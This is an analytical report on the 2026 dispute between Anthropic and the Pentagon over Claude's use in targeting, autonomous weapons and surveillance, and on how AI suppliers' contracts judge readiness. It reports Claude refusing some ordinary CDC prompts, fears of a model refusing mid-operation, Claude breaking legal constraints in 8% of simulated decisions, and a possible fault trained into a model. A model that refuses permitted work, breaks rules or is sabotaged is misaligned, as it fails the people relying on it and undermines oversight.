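In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the US failure to update its records and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission is not a court, and it uses a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, and the White House dismissed the UN council behind it. If the mission is right about the failure to verify, the United States is responsible for that failure whether or not software recommended the target.

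### A limit that covers only full autonomy

Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike at a school in Iran. Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that he said such a use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because the company's principle is that "a human makes the final decision". He thought the military had followed this principle. But he also said that Anthropic doesn't know exactly how the military used its models, so the company had to rely on others to tell it whether a human had made the final decision.

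Anthropic's limit is meant for a different danger, which Amodei described in an interview with CBS News as an army of drones or robots operating with no human soldiers to decide whom to target. The limit doesn't cover a model that recommends targets for people to approve, however little they check. One officer might approve a school as a target in ten seconds because Claude ranked it highly, while another might spend an hour comparing new satellite images and take the school off the list. Both uses comply with the limit because an officer makes the final decision, but only the second has meaningful supervision.

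Central Command hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If one team had approved all of them that day, it would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many people shared the work, and they had probably selected many of the targets years earlier, so this is not an estimate of how long anyone spent on the school. But it shows how easily a faster process can leave little time for checking. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of military AI, warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, worried that officers would use the time AI saves to make more decisions instead of better ones.

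A narrow limit can still be defended because it is easy to understand and leaves most operational choices to the military, where Amodei says they belong. A company that can't find out whether its model helped select a target would have little chance of enforcing a rule about how carefully officers review targets. The military could enforce such a rule by requiring a reviewer to check each target against a recent source the model hadn't used. For Minab, a current satellite image might have been enough. Such checks may become harder because the Pentagon expects people to move from initiating actions to monitoring them, according to its April targeting doctrine.

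### Comparing models with people

Amodei also argued that military decision makers make terrible mistakes even at the best of times. Two US military errors support his argument. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after American forces misidentified their target. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

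It may therefore be fairest to compare a model with people doing the same task, as Horowitz argues for weapons. If a model makes fewer mistakes than its reviewer, requiring the reviewer's approval can lead to more deaths. The West Point cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right with no time limit. If a model got 95% right but the cadet supervising it always stuck to his own answer, the system's accuracy would fall to about 77%.

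People are sometimes more accurate than the model. Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Military Times, while Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Army analysts were correct 84% of the time. Both figures could be out of date.

The biggest practical problem is that armed forces rarely publish how often their people misidentify targets. Waymo can compare its taxis with human drivers because governments and insurers record crashes. After a missile strike, there may be no one on the ground to establish what it hit, and the military responsible has reasons to keep quiet. The Pentagon at first defended the Kabul strike and admitted the mistake only after journalists had investigated. Anyone who claims a model is better than soldiers should produce results for both on the same cases. The human record can be poor, as Michigan's review of its fraud investigators' findings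 showed.

Besides accuracy, accountability is a reason to want a person involved, since a court can try an officer but can't punish a model. But keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for a mistake. By late September, nearly seven months after the Minab strike, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. Palantir had pointed to the data, and Amodei to the human decision. It would also be unfair to put all the blame on an officer who approved a target without the time or information to check it.

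Identical copies of a model tend to fail together, which also counts against using one, and speed makes the problem worse. People who share a bad database have a similar problem, as the old label on the Minab school shows, but they usually work more slowly. Suppose 1% of the labels in a list of 1,000 targets are wrong. At 50 strikes a day, an army would probably hit its first mislabeled target within a few days, and it could then recheck the rest of the list. If it struck all 1,000 on the first day, it would hit about ten mislabeled targets before it could learn from any of them. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, but by then the first day's attack was well under way.

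## Why did Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about readiness?

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. Pentagon officials said the law already limited how the military could use Claude, and that a supplier should have no say beyond that. They did not publicly claim that Claude was reliable enough. The two sides mostly disagreed about who should judge whether Claude was ready, and what a contract should allow until somebody had shown that it was.

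### What Claude was already doing

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the negotiation. The judge ruled mostly for Anthropic, but neither side disputed most of the facts she relied on.

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection.

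Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the scoring system could not block anything. Anthropic had to decide in advance what it would agree to because it could not check later how the model was used.

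### From autumn 2025 to the deadline

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI tools to about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the talks for the Pentagon. He had taken over its AI work in August. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found 25 pages of terms in Anthropic's contract, including a ban on using Claude to plan kinetic strikes (attacks with missiles, bombs or other physical force). If the terms did forbid this, he had good reason to complain, because planning strikes is ordinary military work.

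Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, though the court order doesn't list them. It kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei estimated that these two affected 1% or 2% of the uses the Pentagon wanted. As far as he knew, nobody in the military had run into either limit.

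Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language from early December. On January 15, Amodei wrote that his proposed guardrails came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" in an email quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Meanwhile, Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

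The disagreement worsened after a military raid in early January, when US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro with the help of Palantir software that included Claude. An Anthropic executive later asked Palantir about Claude's role. A senior official told Axios that the question implied disapproval (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). Anthropic denied this and said it discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. Amodei also told the Pentagon, before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the raid.

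Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them, and that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

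Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He pointed out that one threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the other implied Claude was essential to it. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation.

### Anthropic's case on weapons

Hegseth praised what Claude could do at its best, but Amodei was concerned about how consistently it could do it. He told CBS News that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved, and that an autonomous weapon might shoot a civilian or a soldier on its own side.

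Anthropic published no test results to support this claim. The court order says the company based its view on Claude's training and testing but describes no particular test, and Amodei's statement and interview contain no error rates. Amodei's claim was probably right anyway. Horowitz agreed, and in the WARBENCH tests that winter, Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules in 8% of decisions where a legal constraint applied.

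A buyer who knows that a model falls short also needs to know by how much, and what result would be good enough. If Anthropic had published how often Claude mistook civilian vehicles for military ones in simulated attacks, the Pentagon could have challenged the test or run a better one. The Pentagon could have published evidence too. It tests each new Claude model with prompts that mimic real uses and compares the answers with human ones, but it released no results during the dispute.

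Amodei's second argument was about oversight. He asked CBS News to imagine an army of 10 million drones controlled by one person or a small group. Human soldiers are supposed to use common sense and can refuse an unlawful order, but a drone army would have no one to refuse. Better reliability wouldn't solve this problem and could make it worse, because reliable drones would carry out unlawful orders too. So Anthropic could not consistently drop its limit just because a future Claude passed every test. Amodei called for a conversation about accountability but did not say what arrangement would satisfy him.

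Amodei said Anthropic was "not categorically against" fully autonomous weapons. He wrote in his statement that they might prove critical to national defence and that adversaries might build them first. Anthropic had offered to do joint research with the Pentagon to make its models more reliable. Amodei told CBS News that the research could include building prototypes in a sandbox, but that officials weren't interested unless they could do whatever they wanted from the start.

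That is only Anthropic's account, but the offer was close to something Michael said he needed. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes him asking for a "reliable, steady partner" to work with him on autonomy, "because someday it'll be real". Joint trials could have produced the evidence both sides lacked without requiring either to give up its position on the contract first.

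Other critics thought Anthropic's limit was too weak. Tech Justice Law's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) describes a brief that four rights and technology groups filed in March in support of neither side. The groups argued that a limit on fully autonomous warfare does not address the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI, which the military was already using. The strike on the school in Minab fits their concern better than Amodei's.

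### Why surveillance was a different argument

Amodei thought mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values even where it was legal, so Anthropic's objection to it had little to do with whether Claude worked. He wrote that the government can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. One such record may reveal little, but AI can combine millions of them into a full picture of anybody's life. He said the law had not yet adapted to the technology.

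Reliability played a small part in Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance. According to the court order, Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But fixing that problem would not resolve the main objection, and a more accurate surveillance system is more intrusive. Amodei left open the possibility of accepting autonomous weapons one day, but he did not do the same for mass surveillance, which he said did nothing to help the United States keep up with its adversaries.

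The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", as quoted in NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. This missed the point because Amodei's example was a practice he believed was legal, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out.

In reply, Michael told Pirate Wires that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, so it was "nuts" for one of them to forbid the Pentagon from using such data. He also said that domestic surveillance was not the Pentagon's business. The charge of hypocrisy has some force, but a government that reads someone's old posts can put that person under investigation, unlike a company that reads them to train a model.

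The two sides disagreed about surveillance that the military might actually want to do. Michael acknowledged that the department uses data it buys commercially, and he complained that Anthropic didn't want the department to collect people's public information in bulk. Some of that work could be harmless, but a general clause allowing lawful uses would not separate it from the rest.

### The Pentagon's case

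Parnell also denied that the Pentagon wanted to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it was asking only to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", but Fortune (2026) noted that he gave no details of those purposes. Michael spoke more openly about plans to give drone swarms and underwater vehicles more autonomy, and Pirate Wires reported that he did not deny wanting autonomous weapons. His remarks and Parnell's are compatible only if switching on a weapon that then picks its own targets counts as human involvement, even though such a weapon would be autonomous under the Pentagon's own directive.

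Michael argued mainly on democratic grounds. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’*, he said that Congress passes laws, agencies write regulations and the military obeys them, so if a company adds its own rules, someone nobody elected is making military policy. He did not object to guardrails themselves, but he wanted them "tuned for military applications".

In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, Michael also said that, in return, the Pentagon would acknowledge in writing the laws on surveillance and its own policies on autonomous weapons. It had also invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board. If the military misused the technology, he said, "that's on us". This argument is serious because voters can remove a president and courts can try an officer, but neither has much control over a company's usage policy.

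The Pentagon's appeal to existing law and policy was a weaker answer to Anthropic's worry about weapons. When Michael was asked why the Pentagon wouldn't promise that Claude would not make final targeting decisions without a person, he said that law and policy already barred such uses. But Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any particular weapon, and the department can rewrite it, as Trump ordered it to do in June. If Anthropic had accepted the policy in February, it would not have known what the policy would say by the end of the year.

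Officials also pointed out that Anthropic's rivals had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. This was good evidence that the department could find other suppliers, but it did little to show that any model was ready, because a company can sign a contract without testing whether its model can tell soldiers from civilians. A senior official admitted to Axios that the other companies' models were "just behind" Claude for specialized government work. At OpenAI, one of those rivals, senior robotics engineer Caitlin Kalinowski resigned in March, saying that lethal autonomy without human authorization had deserved more deliberation.

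### The Pentagon's own worry about reliability

Michael's reliability concern was with the supplier. After hearing of Anthropic's question to Palantir, he wondered what would happen if the software went down or refused a request during the next operation. Leaders then realized how much they depended on one company, according to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’ when defense leaders realized how*. Until recently, Claude had been the only model authorized for classified work.

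A refusal at the wrong moment could kill people, just as a bad answer could. In 2025, in a less dangerous setting, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

An "all lawful uses" clause would not prevent this kind of failure, though. Models refuse requests mainly because of how their developers trained them, and a new contract would not change that training. The Pentagon could find unwanted refusals by testing Claude on realistic requests before an operation. It could protect itself against an outage by keeping a second supplier, which Michael was right to look for. He also feared that a developer might sabotage a model. Anthropic cannot reach a deployed Claude, so it could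 not interfere during a battle, but somebody could have trained a fault into the model beforehand.

### Missiles and drone swarms

Michael tried to show that Anthropic's limits were unworkable by asking how they would apply in an emergency. In one scenario, hundreds of drones attack a base at night while soldiers sleep, and only an automated laser can shoot them down in time. In another, the military has 90 seconds to respond to a hypersonic missile. He linked the second scenario to Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, which would include interceptors in orbit. AI might have to tell a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to fire.

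Michael said Anthropic granted an exception for each case but wanted the Pentagon to call whenever it needed another. Anthropic told Semafor that this was "patently false" and that every draft it proposed would have let its models support missile defence (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). Michael told Pirate Wires that 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

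The accounts differ on other details too. Michael told the court that the exchange took place on December 4. A defence official said it happened in January and described an intercontinental nuclear missile, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. Without a recording, the exact words are uncertain, but both sides say Anthropic was willing to make an exception for missile defence.

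The scenarios are good evidence that some weapons must act without waiting for a person. They also support a lower standard of reliability for some tasks. Michael argued, for example, that an automatic counterattack in space would carry little risk because few people would be nearby if it hit the wrong target. Neither scenario shows that Claude could do these tasks. The Phalanx gun has defended ships for decades using fixed rules, and a language model might be slower and less accurate than a purpose-built program.

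Michael's better argument was that he couldn't foresee every exception for a department of three million people over the next 20 years. It is also hard to say where full autonomy begins. Amodei accepted partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, but under Directive 3000.09 the same drone can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on the orders its operator gives it. A contract would have to classify each way of using the drone, and the operator might need an answer quickly.

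The Pentagon could ask Anthropic for an exception when it started a missile defence program, since engineers would have to build Claude into the system and test it long before anyone fired a missile. A phone call in the middle of an attack was therefore unlikely. Asking in advance would be slow but not absurd. The main drawback would be that Anthropic gained influence over the program, since it could refuse or ask for something in return. An official told Semafor, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

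In another email quoted by The Next Web, Michael told Amodei that the Pentagon does not separate defensive weapons from offensive ones, a distinction that might have helped. Both of his scenarios were defensive, and the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review. A contract could have copied that exemption. It would have covered much of what Michael cited to make his case, though not everything he wanted, such as swarms of attack drones.

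### What would each side have lost by conceding?

Even if the Pentagon had no plans for either use, it had reasons to refuse a written promise. Michael argued that plans change and that China might develop such weapons. He told CBS News that the Pentagon would never give a company a written promise that limited its ability to defend itself. A promise to Anthropic could also have encouraged other suppliers to ask for limits of their own. These concerns are reasonable, but they imply that the Pentagon might want the uses later. In April it approved a targeting doctrine that said future wars might require completely autonomous systems.

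If nobody had run into Anthropic's limits, the company could have dropped them without changing anything the military was doing at the time. But it couldn't monitor how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have lost its only means of objecting later. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded, which suggests that it would have been reluctant to give way even if its engineers had been more confident about reliability.

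Michael said that at some level "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". Anthropic already did, because it had to rely on the Pentagon to keep any promise about Claude. It is fair to ask why the company trusted officials to honour a contract they could secretly break, but not to follow their own policy. The best answer is that the Pentagon can change its policy alone but needs Anthropic's agreement to change a contract.

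Amodei said one Pentagon draft seemed to accept Anthropic's limits but added phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". With that phrase, the Pentagon could have set the limits aside without Anthropic's agreement.

Both negotiators had other interests. Michael accused Anthropic of leaking the talks to attract OpenAI's researchers and customers who dislike Trump. According to a Washington Post report in the Inquirer, Amodei's stance could help Anthropic recruit before it sold shares to the public. The Next Web reported that financial disclosures show Michael had held stock in xAI, an Anthropic rival. These interests are good reasons to want evidence from somebody else, but they aren't evidence of whether Claude can identify a target.

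### Can a developer judge a mission?

Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic was "a good judge of what our models can do reliably". That is plausible, since its staff train the models and see them fail in many ways. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that the technology "fails in unpredictable ways", and that she hoped Anthropic was asking about the military's goals only to help the military pursue them safely.

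Whether a model is ready depends on the mission as well as the model. Anthropic may know how often Claude misreads a blurred photograph, but it doesn't know what other weapons a commander has, what the enemy is about to do or how many people will die if nobody fires. It also can't see how Claude performs in classified work. A ban on a whole category of weapons is therefore partly a judgment about missions, even if it starts from knowledge of how the model fails.

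CBS News told Amodei that Boeing doesn't tell the military how to use its aircraft. He replied that generals understand aircraft fairly well, while AI is new and changing very fast. But aircraft makers do state limits, such as a maximum speed, which a pilot may exceed in an emergency. Anthropic could similarly have published the conditions in which Claude was unreliable, with the test results, and let commanders decide when the risk was worth taking. This would have answered Michael's complaint about a veto, but not Amodei's fear of a drone army under one person's control. It would also have required Anthropic to disclose evidence it had kept private.

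### Does a lawful use have to work?

A tool can be lawful to use and still not work. Michigan was entitled to look for benefit fraud, but it later reversed 85% of the findings its computer had made alone. In war, attacking an enemy tank is lawful, but a model meant to attack tanks may hit a school bus.

The law does set some requirements for reliability. The law of war requires armed forces to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, so a commander who knowingly used a highly inaccurate weapon in a town could violate it. Directive 3000.09 also requires realistic testing. But neither sets a limit on how many mistakes are acceptable. A contract for all lawful uses leaves that decision to the Pentagon. The Pentagon may be the right body to make it, but someone there still has to produce evidence of how reliable the model is.

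### Where the two sides agreed

The public quarrel hid a good deal of agreement:

| Use | Anthropic | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis and operational planning | Already allowed | Wanted to continue |
| Automated missile defence | Willing to allow it | Wanted it without having to ask for exceptions |
| Other fully autonomous weapons | Possibly later, with better reliability and oversight | Denied wanting weapons without human involvement, but would not rule them out by contract |
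| Mass surveillance of Americans | Refused, even where legal | Called it illegal and not its business, but would accept no limit beyond the law |

Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and both he and Michael said Congress should set the rules. Michael also seemed to accept that AI makes mistakes, at least in office work, since he told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon encourages staff to check what AI has written. He later said the military was working out different levels of autonomy according to the risk, which is close to the idea that a model can be ready for one task but not another.

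A senior Pentagon official told the Washington Post that a human would remain in the loop for every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. So the department was willing to accept an absolute rule about autonomy, provided that it set the rule itself and the rule wasn't part of a supplier's contract.

### Anthropic's position since February

Amodei said in February that frontier models were not reliable enough "today". Anthropic has released more capable models since then, but it does not appear to have announced any change to its two limits or said what test result would lead it to reconsider the limit on weapons. In October its president, Daniela Amodei, still defended the refusal as a matter of principle but accepted that other companies might reasonably want stricter or looser limits, according to Vesti.bg's *Президентът на Anthropic атакува OpenAI заради сделка с Пентагона*. A limit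 that depends on present reliability ought to come with regular tests so that outsiders can tell whether the reason for it still holds.

The Pentagon has largely moved on to other suppliers. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90% of its classified AI work had left Anthropic by September. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Michael said on November 20 that Anthropic's terms still barred "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits Anthropic describes, but he may have been referring to older terms that the company had offered to drop as part of a deal. Publishing the current terms would show which description is accurate.

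## How do contracts deal with disagreement about readiness?

Hegseth had already turned the demand that Anthropic refused into general policy in an AI strategy dated January 9 (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

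Defense One (2026) explains that under such a clause, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that governs force in general. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a standard clause by the 180-day deadline of July 8, and the terms that have become public differ between suppliers.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth gave the same reason for hurrying as in his January speech, that military AI is a race and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, so on its face the board could waive its testing rules for autonomous weapons. The memo doesn't mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure, so Hegseth may not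 have intended this.

Fast deployment can produce evidence about readiness. Hegseth wants operators to try AI tools in the field and report back within days, which should quickly expose common mistakes. Rare mistakes are harder to find this way. He ordered metrics on how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but none specifically on how often models are wrong.

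The memo also calls for the newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them. A unit that can run 20 realistic trials a day would finish 600 in that time. If the model passed them all, the unit could rule out a failure rate above about one in 200. That rate may be low enough for drafting supply orders, but probably not for picking targets.

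### What the suppliers agreed to

Anthropic's contract named the uses it forbade. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, customers promise not to use Claude for certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". For military customers, these always included mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The words "not ready" suggest that a ban could end, but Anthropic decides when Claude is ready, and improving Claude doesn't lift a ban until the company agrees to new terms. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement at first, and while the restrictions were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

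OpenAI accepted limits that mostly follow existing law and policy. It reached a deal with the Pentagon for classified networks on February 27, 2026, and published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) the next day. The post quotes a clause that lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own if a law, a regulation or "Department policy" requires human control.

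OpenAI says it has a red line against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the quoted contract clause forbids this only where another rule requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so the clause may forbid very little. The contract also cites the directive in requiring rigorous testing in realistic environments before anyone uses AI in such weapons. The Pentagon therefore judges a model's readiness under its own rules.

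OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies that existed when the two sides signed. This matters because Trump has since ordered a new version of the directive. But in the published wording on weapons, only the sentence about testing cites the directive by date, January 25, 2023. The ban on directing weapons refers to "Department policy", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that this means whatever policy is in force at the time.

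On March 2, after criticism of the surveillance terms, OpenAI announced an added term under which its models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The term covers the use of personal data that the government buys, the practice that worried Amodei. On its face, this is a firmer promise than the Pentagon had been willing to give Anthropic, although "intentionally" leaves room for data about Americans that the military collects by accident. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had not yet formally signed it. The addition did not change the terms on weapons.

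The only public account of Google's terms comes from the news site The Information, whose report Reuters could not verify. As The Jerusalem Post relays it, the parties agree that nobody should use the system for autonomous weapons, including target selection, or for domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control". But Google gets no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If the Pentagon decides what oversight is appropriate, these restrictions are closer to a statement of shared intentions than a limit. Google defended its approach as responsible, telling CGTN (2026) and other outlets that it was providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms.

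Michael said in March that xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's terms, SecurityWeek reported, but the wording of its agreement doesn't appear to be public.

A supplier can also limit its role by choosing its projects. In February, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

If a commander wanted a model at headquarters to assign targets to drones without a person approving each choice, Anthropic's ban would rule it out. OpenAI's published clause would probably allow it wherever no policy required human control, although OpenAI could object that the use crossed its red line. Under Google's reported terms, the commander would only need to conclude that the oversight was appropriate.

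| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main term | Ban on two named uses | All lawful purposes, with limits tied to law and policy | All lawful uses; Google's reported terms add a statement about human oversight |
| Who judges readiness | Anthropic | The Pentagon, under its testing rules | The Pentagon |
| Who can check compliance | The Pentagon alone | The Pentagon, and OpenAI in part | Unclear from the public terms |
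| Effect of a better model | None until Anthropic agrees to new terms | None on the wording; use outside the cloud would apparently need a new agreement | None; the Pentagon can already expand its use |

### Can a supplier enforce its limits?

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or alter a deployed model, so its limits depended on officials keeping their word. OpenAI says its arrangement is more enforceable. It runs its own safety software, keeps its models in the cloud and involves staff with security clearances. It also uses classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests or answers, which it says let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines.

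These safeguards could expose some violations. For example, a classifier could flag an analyst's request for files on 500 American protesters. Whether a person has reviewed an answer is much harder to detect. A list of 40 vehicles ranked by threat looks the same whether an officer studies it for an hour or software sends it straight to a swarm of drones.

OpenAI also argues that a model that runs only in the cloud can't power a fully autonomous weapon, because the weapon would need to carry the model on board. Horowitz made a similar point about data links, but he accepted that a remote model could plan and direct operations. The commander in the example could therefore keep OpenAI's model in the cloud and still have it choose what the drones attack.

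Anthropic published its objections two days before OpenAI described its deal, so they concerned only the drafts that the Pentagon had offered Anthropic. Amodei complained that one draft let the Pentagon set the limits aside when it saw fit. That complaint also holds for OpenAI's clause on weapons, because the Pentagon writes the policy that determines when the clause applies. The complaint is weaker against OpenAI's technical safeguards, which give the company a chance Anthropic never had to notice misuse.

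A supplier that can block misuse can also block a legitimate operation by mistake. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and can update its classifiers. But under the White House's June memorandum, suppliers must be unable to make material changes to an AI system that forces depend on unless the government approves. If a new classifier blocked requests that the old one allowed, officials could reasonably call that a material change. Neither side appears to have explained publicly how OpenAI's discretion fits with the memorandum.

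OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it found a violation. That would be costly, because the agreement is worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon has other suppliers. Anthropic's exclusion, which a federal judge overturned in August, also gave other companies a reason to avoid a public dispute.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI had not released its contract by early March, and that an OpenAI representative told a critic she was not obliged to share the wording. The Intercept obtained some of the contract documents through a lawsuit. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a February 27 amendment that places OpenAI engineers inside the military, which supports one of the company's claims. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The Google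 and xAI documents have no such section, though the government had not yet produced their contracts for classified networks.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on another document, which describes OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the language. The Pentagon says none of its active contracts with OpenAI contain the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation.

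Although only a draft, the phrase shows how a performance term can measure the wrong thing. A model that never refused would meet the standard even if half its answers were wrong. Refusals are easy for officials to count, and too many would make a model useless, but the contract would also need a limit on errors.

### Exceptions by telephone

Exceptions can make a broad ban more workable. Michael says officials would have had to call Anthropic for each new exception, which the company denies.

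If Anthropic did propose it, commanders had good reason to refuse. In Michael's 90-second missile scenario, an officer would have to reach someone at Anthropic with the right security clearance, describe the threat over a secure line and wait for a decision. That person would know much less than the officer about the attack and the other weapons available. Anthropic would also need cleared staff on call day and night, and a communications failure could leave a base undefended.

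The rule would also have been almost impossible to enforce. Anthropic would probably never have learned that an officer had skipped the call, and the rule would have delayed only the officers who obeyed it.

The two sides could avoid most of these problems by writing categories of exceptions into the contract in advance, as Anthropic says its drafts did for missile defence. Michael's point that he couldn't predict every future use is a good argument for reviewing the list of exceptions regularly, but a weaker one for having no list.

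### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the US government, began with terms close to the Pentagon's. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government use a supplier's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". But the draft did not require suppliers to retrain their models, so it was unclear what would happen if a refusal came from a model's training.

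Suppliers objected, and GSA rewrote the clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new version dropped the broad licence and restricted use to the purposes of each contract. This helps in judging readiness because the agency has to state what it wants the model to do. A contract for summarizing public comments would not cover using the model to stop benefit payments.

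GSA issued the final clause on September 28. It took effect on October 19 for new GSA solicitations, and officials can add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA also planned to include it in a November 6 update to its main schedule of pre-negotiated contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause is currently a "class deviation", a policy that GSA can apply before it makes a formal rule. The formal rulemaking will include another round of public comment.

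Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the final clause still overrides suppliers' commercial terms, which had been one of the industry's main complaints. A supplier's usage policy does not apply where it conflicts with the clause. A ban on surveillance would probably still apply in a contract for summarizing comments, since it would not conflict with the contract.

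Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the terms that matter most for readiness. The government can run automated tests of a model's truthfulness and safety, and it can suspend use of the model at any time. The supplier must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or performance. MeriTalk reports that the model must also come with "commercially reasonable" means for people to oversee it and intervene.

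If the network agent handled 200 alerts a day, it could make 1,400 decisions on its own with a degraded model in the seven days before the agency heard about the change. The March draft had also asked suppliers to try to give agencies at least 30 days to evaluate a major new version before withdrawing the old one. Hegseth's memo also allows 30 days to put a new model into use.

On October 27, while Anthropic was still in a legal fight with the Pentagon, GSA expanded its agreement with the company to give government buyers a 40% discount on use of Claude, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026).

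### Terms that depend on evidence

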